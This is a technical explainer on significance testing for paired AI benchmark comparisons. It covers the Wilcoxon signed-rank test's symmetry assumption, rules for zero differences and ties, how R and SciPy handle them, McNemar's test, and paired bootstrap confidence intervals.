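
For six cases, the mean is 10.5, the variance is 22.75, and the standard deviation is 4.77. The observed W⁺ of 19 is 8.5 above the mean, or 1.78 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.075. Because W⁺ takes only whole-number values, a common correction subtracts 0.5 from the difference, reducing it to 8.0. The p-value is then 0.093, close to the exact value of 0.094.

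### What the test assumes

The p-value is exact if the paired differences are independent and, under the null hypothesis, each has a distribution that is symmetric about zero, meaning that a difference of +d is as likely as −d for every d. Symmetry makes each difference equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. Together with independence, this makes all 64 sign patterns equally likely.

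The differences don't have to be normally distributed or come from the same distribution. Some cases can produce much larger differences than others, as long as the distribution of each case's difference is symmetric about zero. But it must be meaningful to compare the sizes of differences across cases, because the test ranks a 6-point difference on one case above a 4-point difference on another.

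The difference X − Y between two methods' scores is symmetric about zero if the scores are exchangeable. This means that the methods' labels are arbitrary or, formally, that (X, Y) has the same joint distribution as (Y, X). Swapping the scores reverses the sign of the difference, so under exchangeability the difference and its negative have the same distribution.

Two methods can have equal averages without being exchangeable. Suppose a revised prompt gains about 1 point on nine cases out of ten but loses about 9 on the tenth, because it occasionally breaks the output format. Its average matches the old prompt's, but the differences are far from symmetric. Small edits to a method could easily have this effect. Differences in Brier score, a squared-error measure for forecasts, can also be strongly skewed.

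If every answer scores either 0 or 1 and the two methods have equal true averages, the differences between their scores are symmetric around zero. Each difference is −1, 0 or +1, and a true mean of zero requires −1 and +1 to be equally likely. The symmetry assumption is therefore a concern only for graded scores, such as points, ratings and word-overlap measures.

### Pseudomedian, median and mean

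W⁺ can also be calculated without ranks, by averaging every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and counting the positive averages. Each average has the same sign as whichever of its two differences is larger in absolute size, so a positive difference of rank r produces r positive averages, one with itself and one with each of the r − 1 smaller differences. The total number of positive averages is therefore the sum of the positive differences' ranks, which is W⁺. In the example, the six differences give 21 averages, and 19 are positive. The exceptions are −3 (case b with itself) and −1 (cases b and d).

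The test depends on how often the average of two differences is positive. The corresponding population value is the pseudomedian, the median of the average of two independent differences. Its usual estimate, called the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, is the median of the averages in the sample. For the six cases, this estimate is 6, between the median difference of 5 and the mean difference of 7.

The same averages give a confidence interval. To test whether the differences centre on a value m instead of zero, the analyst subtracts m from each difference and repeats the test. W⁺ is then the number of averages above m. With six cases, the test rejects at the 5% level only if all 21 averages are on the same side of m, so the interval runs from the smallest average to the largest, −3 to 20. Its confidence level is 1 − 2/64, or 96.9%, if the differences are symmetric about their centre.

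For a symmetric distribution, the mean, median and pseudomedian coincide, so a test of one is a test of all three. Without symmetry they can differ. The Wilcoxon test is therefore a test of the median only under symmetry, though many textbooks, and Urbano, describe it as a test of the median. For example, suppose A loses between 0 and 1 point on half of all cases and gains between 0 and 10 points on the other half, with every value in each range equally likely. The median difference is zero, but the average of two randomly chosen differences is positive 72.5% of the time, so with enough cases the Wilcoxon test will almost always reject the null hypothesis.

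### Urbano's case against the test

Urbano argues that information retrieval researchers should stop using the Wilcoxon test, and attributes its popularity to textbooks. Urbano examined 25 of them: 11 on general statistics, 6 on non-parametric methods (which do not assume a particular family of distributions, such as the normal) and 8 for specific fields. By Urbano's count, 18 describe non-parametric methods as making no assumptions, often about distributions, and 9 call them "distribution-free". A reader who relied on one of the books would have about a 50% chance of missing the symmetry assumption.

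The books also tend to overstate what the t-test needs. Five apply the normality assumption to the two methods' scores, although the test uses only the differences. Only two apply it to the average of the differences, where it matters in practice. Only ten discuss how this average becomes approximately normal as the number of cases grows, even if the individual differences are not normal. A student could easily conclude that the t-test is invalid for non-normal scores and that the Wilcoxon test is always safe.

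To see how skewed real differences are, Urbano used results from TREC, a series of evaluations in which many search systems answer the same queries. The 1,209 sets of results formed 53,703 pairs of systems from the same evaluation. For each pair, Urbano measured the skewness of the differences at a sample size of 50 queries. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the long tail is on the right.

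The median absolute skewness was about 0.5, and a quarter of the pairs had about 1 or more. Some of this skewness is noise, since even 50 draws from a normal distribution typically have an absolute skewness of about 0.2. Symmetric distributions with heavy tails can also produce skewed samples, but Urbano found much more skewness in the TREC data than such tails would explain.

Urbano then simulated differences with a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each setting and testing at the 5% level. In an initial demonstration with a skewed distribution, the Wilcoxon test rejected in 11.7% of samples with 50 cases, 62.9% with 500 and 100% with 5,000. The t-test rejected in 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.0%. For symmetric but non-normal distributions, such as those with heavy tails or only a few possible values, both tests stayed close to 5% with 50 or more cases.

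The main simulation used degrees of skewness matched to the TREC pairs. The table gives the false positive rates for equal means.

| Skewness (percentile among TREC pairs) | Wilcoxon, 50 cases | Wilcoxon, 500 | Wilcoxon, 5,000 | t-test, 50 cases | t-test, 500 | t-test, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (25th) | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 (50th) | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
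| 1 (75th) | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 (90th) | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 3 (99th) | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 (99.9th) | 49.3% | 100% | 100% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% |

With 50 queries, a traditional size for a TREC collection, the skewness of a typical pair would add few false positives. AI benchmarks often have hundreds or thousands of cases, enough for even mild skewness to add many more. The exact rates depend on the shape of the simulated distributions as well as their skewness, and the simulations were calibrated on search systems, not language models. But the rise in false positives with more cases follows from how the test works.

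Skewness also affects the t-test. With only five cases, it rejected in 8.4% of samples in the initial demonstration and in 18.9% at the highest skewness in the main simulation. The Wilcoxon test produced no false positives with five cases, but only because it cannot reject at all with so few.

### Why more data makes the error worse

Suppose each difference is 1 − E, where E is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The true mean difference is then zero, but method A gains up to 1 point on 63% of cases and loses on the rest, sometimes by several points. The average of two independent differences is positive if their values of E add up to less than 2, which has a probability of 1 − 3e⁻², or 0.594.

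W⁺ therefore tends towards 59.4% of its maximum, whereas the null distribution is centred on 50%, and more data does not correct this difference. The gap between the two centres grows roughly with n² and the standard deviation of the null distribution with n^1.5, so the gap measured in standard deviations grows roughly with √n. It is about 1.2 with 50 cases, 3.6 with 500 and 11.5 with 5,000, and the test rejects at about 1.96.

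For the t-test, by contrast, the sample mean difference is centred on zero if the true mean difference is zero, even when the differences are skewed. Skewness affects only the shape of the t statistic's distribution, and this effect fades as n grows.

The Wilcoxon test can even favour the method with the lower average. If every difference in this example is 0.1 points lower, A's true mean difference is −0.1, but the average of two differences is positive 53.7% of the time. With 5,000 cases, W⁺ would typically be about 4.6 standard deviations above its null mean and the t statistic would be about −7, so the Wilcoxon test would show a highly significant advantage for A and the t-test a highly significant advantage for B. Both calculations are correct, because the pseudomedian of the differences is positive and their mean is negative. An evaluator who wants the higher average score should choose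 B.

### The case for the test

Demšar (2006) made an influential argument for using the Wilcoxon test in machine learning in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Demšar compared classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, across data sets. Each paired difference was between two classifiers' overall scores on one data set, and a study might have only five to thirty differences.

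Demšar objects to the t-test in this setting for three reasons. A 2-point gain on one data set may not be comparable to a 2-point gain on another, so the average is hard to interpret. With fewer than about 30 data sets, the t-test needs the differences to be roughly normal, and a sample that small is not enough to check this. Outliers also inflate the standard error. Using ranks reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, because the test still compares the sizes of differences across data sets.

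Demšar's example compares two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and since the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21, the difference is significant at the 5% level. It is also significant under a paired t-test on the same data (p = 0.014). The differences have a skewness of about 1.1, which would be a serious problem with 500 data sets but should matter much less with 14. Demšar's advice is therefore more defensible for a few data sets than for thousands of questions in one benchmark.

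The six-case example shows that the test resists outliers. If A's lead on case c were 90 points instead of 20, the ranks would not change, so the Wilcoxon p-value would still be 0.094 and the Hodges-Lehmann estimate would still be 6. Although the mean difference would rise from 7 to 18.7, the standard error would grow by a larger factor, so the t-test's p-value would rise from 0.10 to 0.25. The Wilcoxon test's resistance to outliers is useful if the 90-point lead comes from a scoring error. But if B really failed on that case, an evaluator who cares about average scores would want the full loss to count.

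Demšar later co-wrote a tutorial, *Time for a Change* (2016), that is more explicit about symmetry. In it, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues warn that the Wilcoxon test is miscalibrated when the differences are asymmetric. They write that, strictly speaking, an analyst should first test for symmetry, but that this is cumbersome and failing to reject symmetry does not prove it. Their own frequentist analysis follows the common practice of skipping the check.

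Some researchers recommend a Bayesian version of the test that does not assume symmetry. It repeatedly assigns random weights to the observed differences and calculates the weighted share of pairs of differences whose sum is positive. The result is the probability that this share exceeds one half. In a comparison of two classifiers on 54 data sets, this probability was close to 1, which agrees with the Wilcoxon p-value of about one in a million. Like W⁺, the method is based on the share of pairs with a positive sum, so it still does not test the mean.

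Simulations also offer some support for the Wilcoxon test. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Parapar, Losada and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each search system's results on each of 50 queries. To simulate a true null hypothesis, they drew two sets of results from the same model and repeated this 1,000 times. To simulate a false one, they altered the model before drawing the second set. The Wilcoxon test detected real differences more often than the t-test did, and its false positive rate was acceptable.

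Urbano suggests that the results conflict because Parapar and colleagues tested the Wilcoxon test under exactly the condition it needs. They compared sets of results from the same model, which are exchangeable by construction, so the differences between them are symmetric. Systems with equal averages need not have symmetric differences. The criticism also applies to part of the evidence in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025), which recommends the Wilcoxon test with a correction for multiple comparisons. Its simulated null hypotheses also use several sets of results from one model. The recommendation draws on real TREC results as well, where the corrected Wilcoxon test had the most power. However, power comparisons are hard to interpret if one of the tests also rejects too many true null hypotheses.

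Not all simulations favour the Wilcoxon test. For *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) computed more than 500 million p-values from simulated search data. According to Urbano's later account, the study recommends the t-test and advises against the Wilcoxon test.

Much of this dispute is about the null hypothesis. Parapar and colleagues take it to be that both sets of results come from the same population, while Urbano takes it to be that the averages are equal. The first hypothesis, full exchangeability, is the right one for an evaluator who wants to know whether two services host the same model. If the outputs come from one model under the same settings, the service labels are arbitrary and the Wilcoxon test has the correct false positive rate. A skewed set of differences would then be evidence that the services are not equivalent,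 but a rejection would not establish which one has the higher average score.

### When scores are bounded or not normal

Recent AI papers still choose the Wilcoxon test because their scores are not normally distributed. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest replies for volunteers on a suicide-prevention chat line. They compared this model with three general-purpose models on 3,097 replies in Hebrew and 2,997 in Arabic, and described the Wilcoxon test as appropriate for "bounded and non-normally distributed evaluation measures".

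Bounded scores are not a good reason to choose the Wilcoxon test over the t-test. They cannot be exactly normal, but with about 3,000 replies the average difference should be close enough to normal for the t-test. Bounds also don't make the differences symmetric, and if the null hypothesis is equal averages, the Wilcoxon test is most vulnerable to skewness in samples this large. One of the measures, perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), has no upper bound.

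Most of the paper's conclusions probably don't depend on the test. In Arabic, for example, the new model scored 20.4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the counsellors' replies, and no other model scored above 0.9. The gap in Hebrew perplexity was much smaller, 3.34 against 3.52 for the closest competitor, so a confidence interval for the mean difference would be useful there.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes the differences are independent. The replies in each language came from only 200 conversations, and replies from the same conversation share a person, a situation and a history. Astrin and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻⁷⁴, which were calculated as if thousands of differences were independent. The t-test makes the same assumption, so switching to it would not solve this problem.

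In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five AI models. They chose the Wilcoxon test because it does not assume normal differences, but their explanation does not mention that it assumes symmetric ones. In the human ratings, the differences in informativeness and faithfulness have p-values below 0.01 for all five models. Three of the differences in coherence have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so those results are more likely to change under another test. Liu and colleagues also pooled scores from five data sets. If a model does slightly better than humans on most of them and much worse on one, pooling produces skewed differences, which distort the test.

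*Papers-to-Posts* (2024), a study of a tool for turning research papers into blog posts, used the sign test because the differences between users' satisfaction ratings for the new tool and a baseline were asymmetric. The sign test counts only how many differences are positive and how many are negative. It doesn't assume symmetry, but its null hypothesis is that gains and losses are equally frequent, so, like any count of wins, it can favour the method with the lower average.

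### The sign-flip test on the mean

A sign-flip permutation test compares averages without assuming normality. It works like the Wilcoxon test but uses the original differences instead of ranks. The analyst calculates the mean difference for every possible pattern of signs and counts how many patterns give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. This is the test from Chandrahas's library that gave a p-value of 0.074 for the twelve cases. For larger samples, software draws random sign patterns instead of listing them all.

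The sign-flip test has the same exact null hypothesis as the Wilcoxon test, that the differences are symmetric about zero. It also has the same minimum p-value, 2/2ⁿ, so it cannot reject at the 5% level with five cases either. But the two tests behave differently if the averages are equal and the differences are skewed.

Randomly flipping the signs of the observed differences D gives their mean a variance of ΣD²/n². If the true mean difference is zero, ΣD²/n approaches Var(D) as n grows, so the variance of the flipped mean approaches Var(D)/n, which is also the variance of the actual mean difference over repeated samples. Both distributions are centred on zero and close to normal for large n, so the p-value becomes approximately correct for the hypothesis of equal averages, even if the differences are skewed. It can still be wrong when there are few cases and the differences are strongly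 skewed.

Otero and colleagues tested an extension of this method to several search systems. It shuffles the systems' scores within each query. With two systems, each shuffle either swaps the scores, which flips the sign of their difference, or leaves them in place. Among the procedures that correct for multiple comparisons, only this one matched the intended 5% false positive rate when all the systems were equal; the others rejected too rarely. But the simulated systems were exchangeable, so this result does not show how the method handles skewness. Urbano notes that earlier studies generally suggest that permutation and bootstrap tests keep to the intended false positive rate, but that nobody has yet tested them against increasing skewness, as the paper does for the t-test and the Wilcoxon test.

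The choice between these tests is hardest with a small sample. The twelve differences in the running example have a skewness of about −0.5, the same size as the median in Urbano's TREC data, but twelve draws from a symmetric distribution could easily produce that value. The evaluator cannot tell from these data whether symmetry holds, so they should choose the test before seeing the scores, based on whether the question is about average performance or about any difference between the methods.

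## Zero differences and tied ranks

The running example has three zero differences, and eight of the other nine differences are tied with at least one other. The signed-rank test needs extra rules for both zeros and ties. The p-value for the twelve cases is 0.074 or 0.035 depending on the rule for zeros, so A's lead is significant at the 5% level under one rule but not the other.

### Why zeros and ties are common

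The classical derivation of the test assumes that differences vary continuously, as exact weights or lengths do, so no difference is exactly zero and no two are exactly equal in size.

Benchmark scores are much coarser. If each answer is marked right or wrong, the difference is zero whenever both methods succeed or both fail. The two best models in Chandrahas's MMLU comparison can disagree on at most 21% of the questions, so at least 79% of their differences are zero. A rubric with whole points from 0 to 10 allows only eleven absolute differences, which guarantees many ties on a benchmark with hundreds of cases. Comparing two versions of one method produces more zeros, because a small change to a prompt leaves many scores unchanged.

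### Average ranks for ties

Tied differences each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Leaving the zeros aside for now, the five differences of size 1 in the running example occupy ranks 1 to 5, so each gets rank 3. The three differences of size 2 occupy ranks 6 to 8, so each gets rank 7. The single difference of size 3 gets rank 9. In general, if t differences are tied and the number of smaller differences is a, each tied difference gets rank a + (t + 1)/2.

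An analyst could instead break ties at random, but the result would depend on chance. A's only loss, on case 07, could get rank 6, 7 or 8, giving a p-value of 0.055, 0.074 or 0.098 respectively.

Averaging leaves the total of the ranks unchanged but makes them less spread out, which reduces the variance of W⁺. A group of t tied differences lowers the sum of the squared ranks by (t³ − t)/12. Each rank contributes a quarter of its square to the variance, so the corrected formula is

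variance of W⁺ = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24 − Σ(t³ − t)/48

where the sum runs over the groups of ties. For the nine nonzero differences, this is 71.25 − (120 + 24)/48 = 68.25.

Ties also change the exact distribution, so tables for untied ranks can be wrong. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt gave the example 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, −4. With average ranks, −4 has rank 7, and 14 of the 128 sign patterns have a negative rank sum of 7 or less, for a one-sided p-value of 0.109. If three of the 1s increase to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the ties disappear and the count rises to 19 patterns. The p-value rises to 0.148, so the evidence that the values are positive is weaker even though three of them increased.

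### Three rules for zeros

Frank Wilcoxon's original 1945 paper did not cover zero differences. He later recommended dropping them, and Pratt proposed ranking them first and then dropping them. Some software offers a third rule that splits their ranks.

- **Dropping zeros (Wilcoxon).** Remove the zero differences, rank the rest by absolute size and add up the ranks for each sign.
- **Pratt's rule.** Rank all the differences, including the zeros, which get the lowest ranks. Then discard the zeros' ranks and add up the others for each sign.
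- **Splitting.** Rank all the differences, as in Pratt's rule, but add half of the zeros' total rank to the positive sum and half to the negative sum.

The twelve cases have these ranks:

| Absolute difference | Cases | Rank with zeros dropped | Rank with zeros included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | none | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

A's only loss is one of the differences of size 2, so the negative rank sum is 7 with zeros dropped and 10 under Pratt's rule. Splitting gives 13, because it adds half of the zeros' rank total of 6.

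### Counting the sign patterns

A zero has no sign to flip, so the nine nonzero differences have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sign patterns under the null hypothesis. The one-sided count is the number of patterns with a negative rank sum no larger than the observed one. Only a few kinds of pattern come close:

| Losses for A | Patterns | Negative sum, zeros dropped | Negative sum, Pratt |
|---|---|---|---|
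| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of size 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| One of size 2 (observed) | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| One of size 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Two of size 1 | 10 | 6 | 12 |

With zeros dropped, the sum is 7 or less in 1 + 5 + 3 + 10 = 19 patterns. Doubling for the other direction gives a p-value of 38/512, or 0.074. Under Pratt's rule, the sum is 10 or less in 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 patterns, so the p-value is 18/512, or 0.035.

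Splitting gives the same exact p-value as Pratt's rule, because it adds 3 to the negative sum in every pattern, which leaves the patterns in the same order. It is convenient because W⁺ can still be calculated from the averages of every pair of differences, as in the previous section, by counting each positive average as one and each average of exactly zero as half. The twelve differences have 78 such averages, 61 positive and 8 zero, so the positive rank sum is 61 + 4 = 65.

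The sign test leaves out zeros, whereas the win rate of 79% counted each zero as half a win. A has eight wins and one loss. Ten of the 512 possible win-loss patterns have at most one loss, so the two-sided p-value is 20/512, or 0.039.

The sign-flip test on the mean uses the differences themselves, so it needs no rule for zeros or ties. Its p-value of 0.074 comes from the same 19 sign patterns as the signed-rank test with zeros dropped. The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.044, which is significant at the 5% level, unlike the sign-flip result.

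### Why the two rules disagree

With k zeros, Pratt's rule adds k to the rank of every nonzero difference. The negative sum therefore becomes

W⁻ (Pratt) = W⁻ (zeros dropped) + k × number of losses

and the positive sum changes in the same way with the number of wins. Pratt's rule is in effect a mixture of the signed-rank test and the sign test, and the sign test's share grows with the number of zeros.

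In the running example, the mixture favours A, whose one loss is larger than most of its wins. If the zeros are dropped, two losses of size 1 count less against A than one loss of size 2, but under Pratt's rule they count more. Pratt's rule would therefore tend to work against a method with many small losses and few large ones.

Pratt's rule can also give the larger p-value. SAS's *Modifications of the Wilcoxon signed rank test and exact p-values* includes a made-up sample with 17 negative differences, 9 positive ones and 4 zeros. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.045 with zeros dropped and 0.051 under Pratt's rule. Pratt's rule gives the larger value here because it puts more weight on the counts of differences, which favour the negative side less strongly than the sizes do. In another SAS example, with ten patients and two zeros, both rules give 0.0234. Pratt's rule is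 not more conservative on every data set, although SciPy's documentation describes it as "more conservative".

Both exact p-values are valid under the test's usual assumptions, however many zeros there are. The evaluator should still choose the rule before seeing the scores.

### Pratt's paradox

Pratt objected to dropping zeros because it can make a sample look more positive when its values go down. The example has thirteen values:

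0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

Dropping the zero leaves twelve values, and −18 has rank 12. Of the 4,096 sign patterns, 70 have a negative rank sum of 12 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0171. Subtracting 0.5 from every value turns the zero into −0.5, with rank 1, and −18 into −18.5, with rank 13, so the negative rank sum is 14. Of the 8,192 sign patterns for thirteen nonzero values, 109 have a negative rank sum of 14 or less, so the p-value falls to 0.0133.

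At a one-sided threshold of 1.5%, the original sample is not significantly positive, but the lowered sample is. This happens because the test discards the zero in the original sample and ranks only the other twelve values. In the lowered sample, the zero becomes slightly negative, so the test includes it as a thirteenth value. This value is only weak evidence against a positive result, but including it raises every other rank by one.

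Pratt's rule avoids the paradox. For the original sample, the zero takes rank 1, −18 takes rank 13, and 49 of the 4,096 patterns are at least as extreme, for a p-value of 0.0120. Lowering the values raises the p-value to 0.0133, as it should. Pratt proved that, under this rule, raising the values never turns a significantly positive sample into a non-significant one.

### Which rule has more power

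Neither rule always has more power, as William Conover showed in 1973 with two kinds of whole-number differences. Pratt's rule has more power when every value on the scale is equally likely under the null hypothesis and the probabilities rise steadily from the lowest value to the highest under the alternative. Dropping the zeros has more power when the differences follow a binomial distribution centred on zero under the null hypothesis, like the number of heads in a fixed number of fair coin tosses minus the expected number, and the alternative is a biased coin.

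A scale from −2 to +2 shows why. For a small advantage of either kind, the most powerful test would give a difference of size 2 twice the weight of a difference of size 1. The two rules give these weights:

| Expected sample | Zeros | Size 1 | Size 2 | Relative weight of size 2, zeros dropped | Relative weight of size 2, Pratt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, 100 cases | 20 | 40 | 40 | 2.95 | 1.99 |
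| Binomial, 160 cases | 60 | 80 | 20 | 2.23 | 1.50 |

Pratt's rule is almost exactly right in the first row, and dropping the zeros is closer in the second.

Many AI benchmarks look more like the second row, with many zeros and few big differences. Suppose 800 of 1,000 differences are zero, 150 have size 1 and 50 have size 2. Pratt's rule then gives a difference of size 2 only 1.11 times the weight of a difference of size 1, so it makes little use of the sizes. Dropping the zeros before ranking raises the ratio to 2.32.

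However, Derrick and White (2017) found that Pratt's rule is more likely to keep the intended false positive rate for ratings on an evenly spaced scale. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid the paradox has a good reason to choose Pratt's rule. If the sizes of the differences matter and most differences are zero, dropping the zeros is probably better, and a test on the mean needs no special rule for zeros.

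### What software does

R, a free programming language for statistics, recently changed how it handles zeros. Older versions dropped them. Version 4.6.0, released on 24 April 2026 (Bengtsson, *R 4.6 is Available*, 2026), introduced exact p-values for data with ties and uses Pratt's rule in calculating them, according to the R Project's help page for the test, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*. Previously, R calculated exact p-values only for data without ties, according to an earlier R Project help page. The new calculation uses the recursion from the previous section, with the actual ranks in place of 1 to n.

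By default, R calculates an exact p-value for fewer than 50 cases and an approximate one otherwise. In R 4.6, the exact calculation uses Pratt's rule, but the approximate one drops the zeros. The approximate calculation will follow Pratt's rule from version 4.7.0, which is not out yet. The R Project's *R Developer Page* lists 4.6.1, from June 2026, as the latest release, and versions like 4.7.0 normally appear in spring.

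SciPy 1.15.2 drops zero differences by default and offers Pratt's rule and splitting as options. If the data have ties or zeros, it tries every sign pattern for up to 13 cases and uses the normal approximation for more than that. SciPy's developers warn that the approximation may not be very accurate just above that limit, which they chose partly to save computing time.

SAS, a commercial statistics package, also drops zeros in its standard procedure and gives exact p-values when there are at most 20 nonzero differences. Users can download a separate program for Pratt's rule.

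Applying these rules to the twelve cases gives the following p-values:

| Software and setting | Zeros | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy 1.15.2, default | Dropped | Exact | 0.074 |
| SciPy 1.15.2, Pratt option | Pratt | Exact | 0.035 |
| R before 4.6.0, default | Dropped | Normal approximation | 0.069 |
| R 4.6.1, default | Pratt | Exact | 0.035 |
| R 4.6.1, approximation requested | Dropped | Normal approximation | 0.069 |

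The two approximate results include R's default correction of 0.5 for whole-number sums. Rerunning an old R script in version 4.6.1 could turn a non-significant result into a significant one on the same data.

Programming errors are another source of disagreement. The *NEWS* (2026) file for the R package DiscreteTests records a September 2026 fix for a bug that could make the standard deviation negative under Pratt's rule. Dalgaard's *R 4.6.1 is released* (2026) lists a fix for a smaller problem in R itself, which affected an optional, more refined version of the normal approximation. Results from versions 4.6.0 and 4.6.1 can therefore differ if the analyst uses that option.

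Rounding errors can hide ties. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, so two differences that should be equal may differ in the seventeenth decimal place. If the scores in the running example ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, the three differences of size 2 would become 0.5 − 0.3, 0.9 − 0.7 and 0.4 − 0.6. In standard computer arithmetic, these have three slightly different sizes. A's loss is the smallest, so it gets rank 6 instead of 7, and the p-value with zeros dropped falls from 0.074 to 0.066. SciPy's documentation recommends computing the differences, rounding them and passing only the rounded values to the test. The development version of R treats nearly equal differences as ties by default, and the R Project has also added a setting for catching differences that are almost zero.

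A paper that uses the signed-rank test should state the rule for zeros, the number of zeros, whether the p-value is exact, and the software version. For example, it could say "exact signed-rank test in R 4.6.1, Pratt's rule, average ranks for ties; 3 of 12 differences were zero."

### Right-or-wrong scores and McNemar's test

If every answer is scored as right or wrong, all the nonzero differences have size 1 and share one average rank. The negative rank sum is then that rank multiplied by the number of losses, so the signed-rank test reduces to the sign test. The rule for zeros does not affect the exact p-value, because it changes the shared rank but not the number of losses.

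Suppose two methods answer 40 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 20 | 9 |
| A wrong | 1 | 10 |

A answers 29 questions correctly and B answers 21. The methods agree on 30 questions, so the differences on those questions are zero. They disagree on the other ten, which statisticians call discordant cases. A is right on nine of these and B on one.

Under the null hypothesis, each discordant case is equally likely to favor either method, so the p-value for a nine-to-one split is the probability of a split at least as uneven, 22/1,024 or 0.021. The signed-rank test gives the same p-value. Once the zeros are dropped, all ten differences tie at rank 5.5, so the one negative difference gives a negative rank sum of 5.5. Eleven of the 1,024 possible sign patterns have a negative sum that small, and doubling for a two-sided test gives 22/1,024.

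This version of the sign test is McNemar's exact test. Its better-known approximate form uses only the two discordant counts, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

For discordant counts of 9 and 1, the statistic is 64/10 = 6.4, with a p-value of 0.011. A common correction replaces b − c with |b − c| − 1, which gives 4.9 and a p-value of 0.027. With so few discordant cases, the exact test is better, and it is easy to compute.

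The number of discordant cases limits what the test can detect, even on a large benchmark. If two models disagree on only five of 2,000 questions, the test cannot reject at the 5% level, and neither can the signed-rank test with five cases. The limit also applies to graded scores, whichever rule is used for zeros, because only nonzero differences have signs to flip.

For graded scores, the sign test usually has less power than the signed-rank test because it ignores the sizes of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed and the sample is large, the sign test needs about 1.5 times as many cases to reach the same power. It can have more power than the signed-rank test if the distribution has heavy tails.

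### Zeros still count in the mean difference

A zero contains no evidence about which method is better, but it does affect the estimate of how much better. McNemar's test gives the same p-value for nine wins and one loss whatever the number of questions on which the methods agree:

| Cases | Zero differences | Mean difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 80 points | 0.021 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 points | 0.021 |
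| 1,000 | 990 | 0.8 points | 0.021 |

On ten cases, A's accuracy is 90% and B's is 10%. On 1,000 cases, their accuracies are nearly the same, and A's lead has a standard error of 0.32 points and a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. Someone choosing between the methods would probably care about the first gap and might reasonably ignore the second if A cost more to run.

Analysts can lose this information if they delete the zeros from the results table before running a test and then calculate the average from the same table. In the running example, the differences add up to 10. Dividing by all twelve cases gives 0.83, but dividing by the nine nonzero differences gives 1.11, which overstates A's lead by a third. *Errors in wilcox family functions* (Lakshman, 2024) reported a similar error in R, which once removed zeros before estimating the pseudomedian, so the values 0, 1 and 2 gave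 an estimate of 1.5 instead of 1.

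## Bootstrap confidence intervals that resample cases

For the twelve cases, the paired t interval for the mean difference runs from 0.03 to 1.64. It relies on a standard error formula and the t distribution. The bootstrap replaces both with a simulation that repeatedly draws new sets of cases from the observed ones, with replacement, and records how much the mean difference varies from set to set. The same procedure works for medians, ratios and other statistics whose standard errors have no simple formula, but on small benchmarks its intervals are usually too narrow.

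### Drawing new sets of cases

To measure the standard error directly, an evaluator would draw many benchmarks from the population of cases and run both methods on each. This is rarely possible, so the bootstrap uses the observed cases in place of the population. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) gives the general rule of drawing new samples in the same way as the original sample. On a shared benchmark, the makers chose the cases and then both methods answered each one, so the bootstrap should resample cases.

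```
ids = list of unique case identifiers
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw = len(ids) identifiers picked from ids, with replacement
    a = mean of all A's scores on the drawn cases
    b = mean of all B's scores on the drawn cases
    save a - b
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the saved values
```

A case that comes up three times counts three times. One draw from the running example might be 03, 05, 05, 07, 01, 12, 08, 02, 11, 05, 09, 06, which includes case 05 three times and leaves out cases 04 and 10. On these cases A averages 6.67 and B 5.50, so the program saves a difference of 1.17.

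The standard deviation of the saved values is the bootstrap standard error. For a mean, we can calculate it without simulation. The squared distances of the twelve differences from their mean add up to 17.67, so the bootstrap standard error is √(17.67/12/12), or 0.350. The usual formula divides by 11 instead of 12 at the first step, which gives 0.366. The bootstrap value is always the usual value multiplied by √((n − 1)/n), so the two hardly differ with hundreds of cases.

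The saved values centre on the observed 0.83, not on the true mean difference, so the bootstrap measures the precision of the estimate but cannot improve it. More repetitions reduce only the simulation noise. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use and more for borderline results.

### Why both methods need the same draw

If the program drew separate sets of cases for A and B, A might get mostly easy cases and B mostly hard ones, so differences in difficulty would bring back the variation that pairing had removed. In the running example, drawing the cases separately raises the standard error from 0.350 to 0.956, close to the unpaired formula's 0.999.

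This mistake is easy to make in software. SciPy's *bootstrap* function treats two lists of scores as unpaired unless the user sets an option. Passing it the single list of paired differences avoids the problem.

Drawing single rows from the results table also breaks the pairs. A draw of 24 rows could include case 05 for A but not for B, or 14 of A's rows and 10 of B's.

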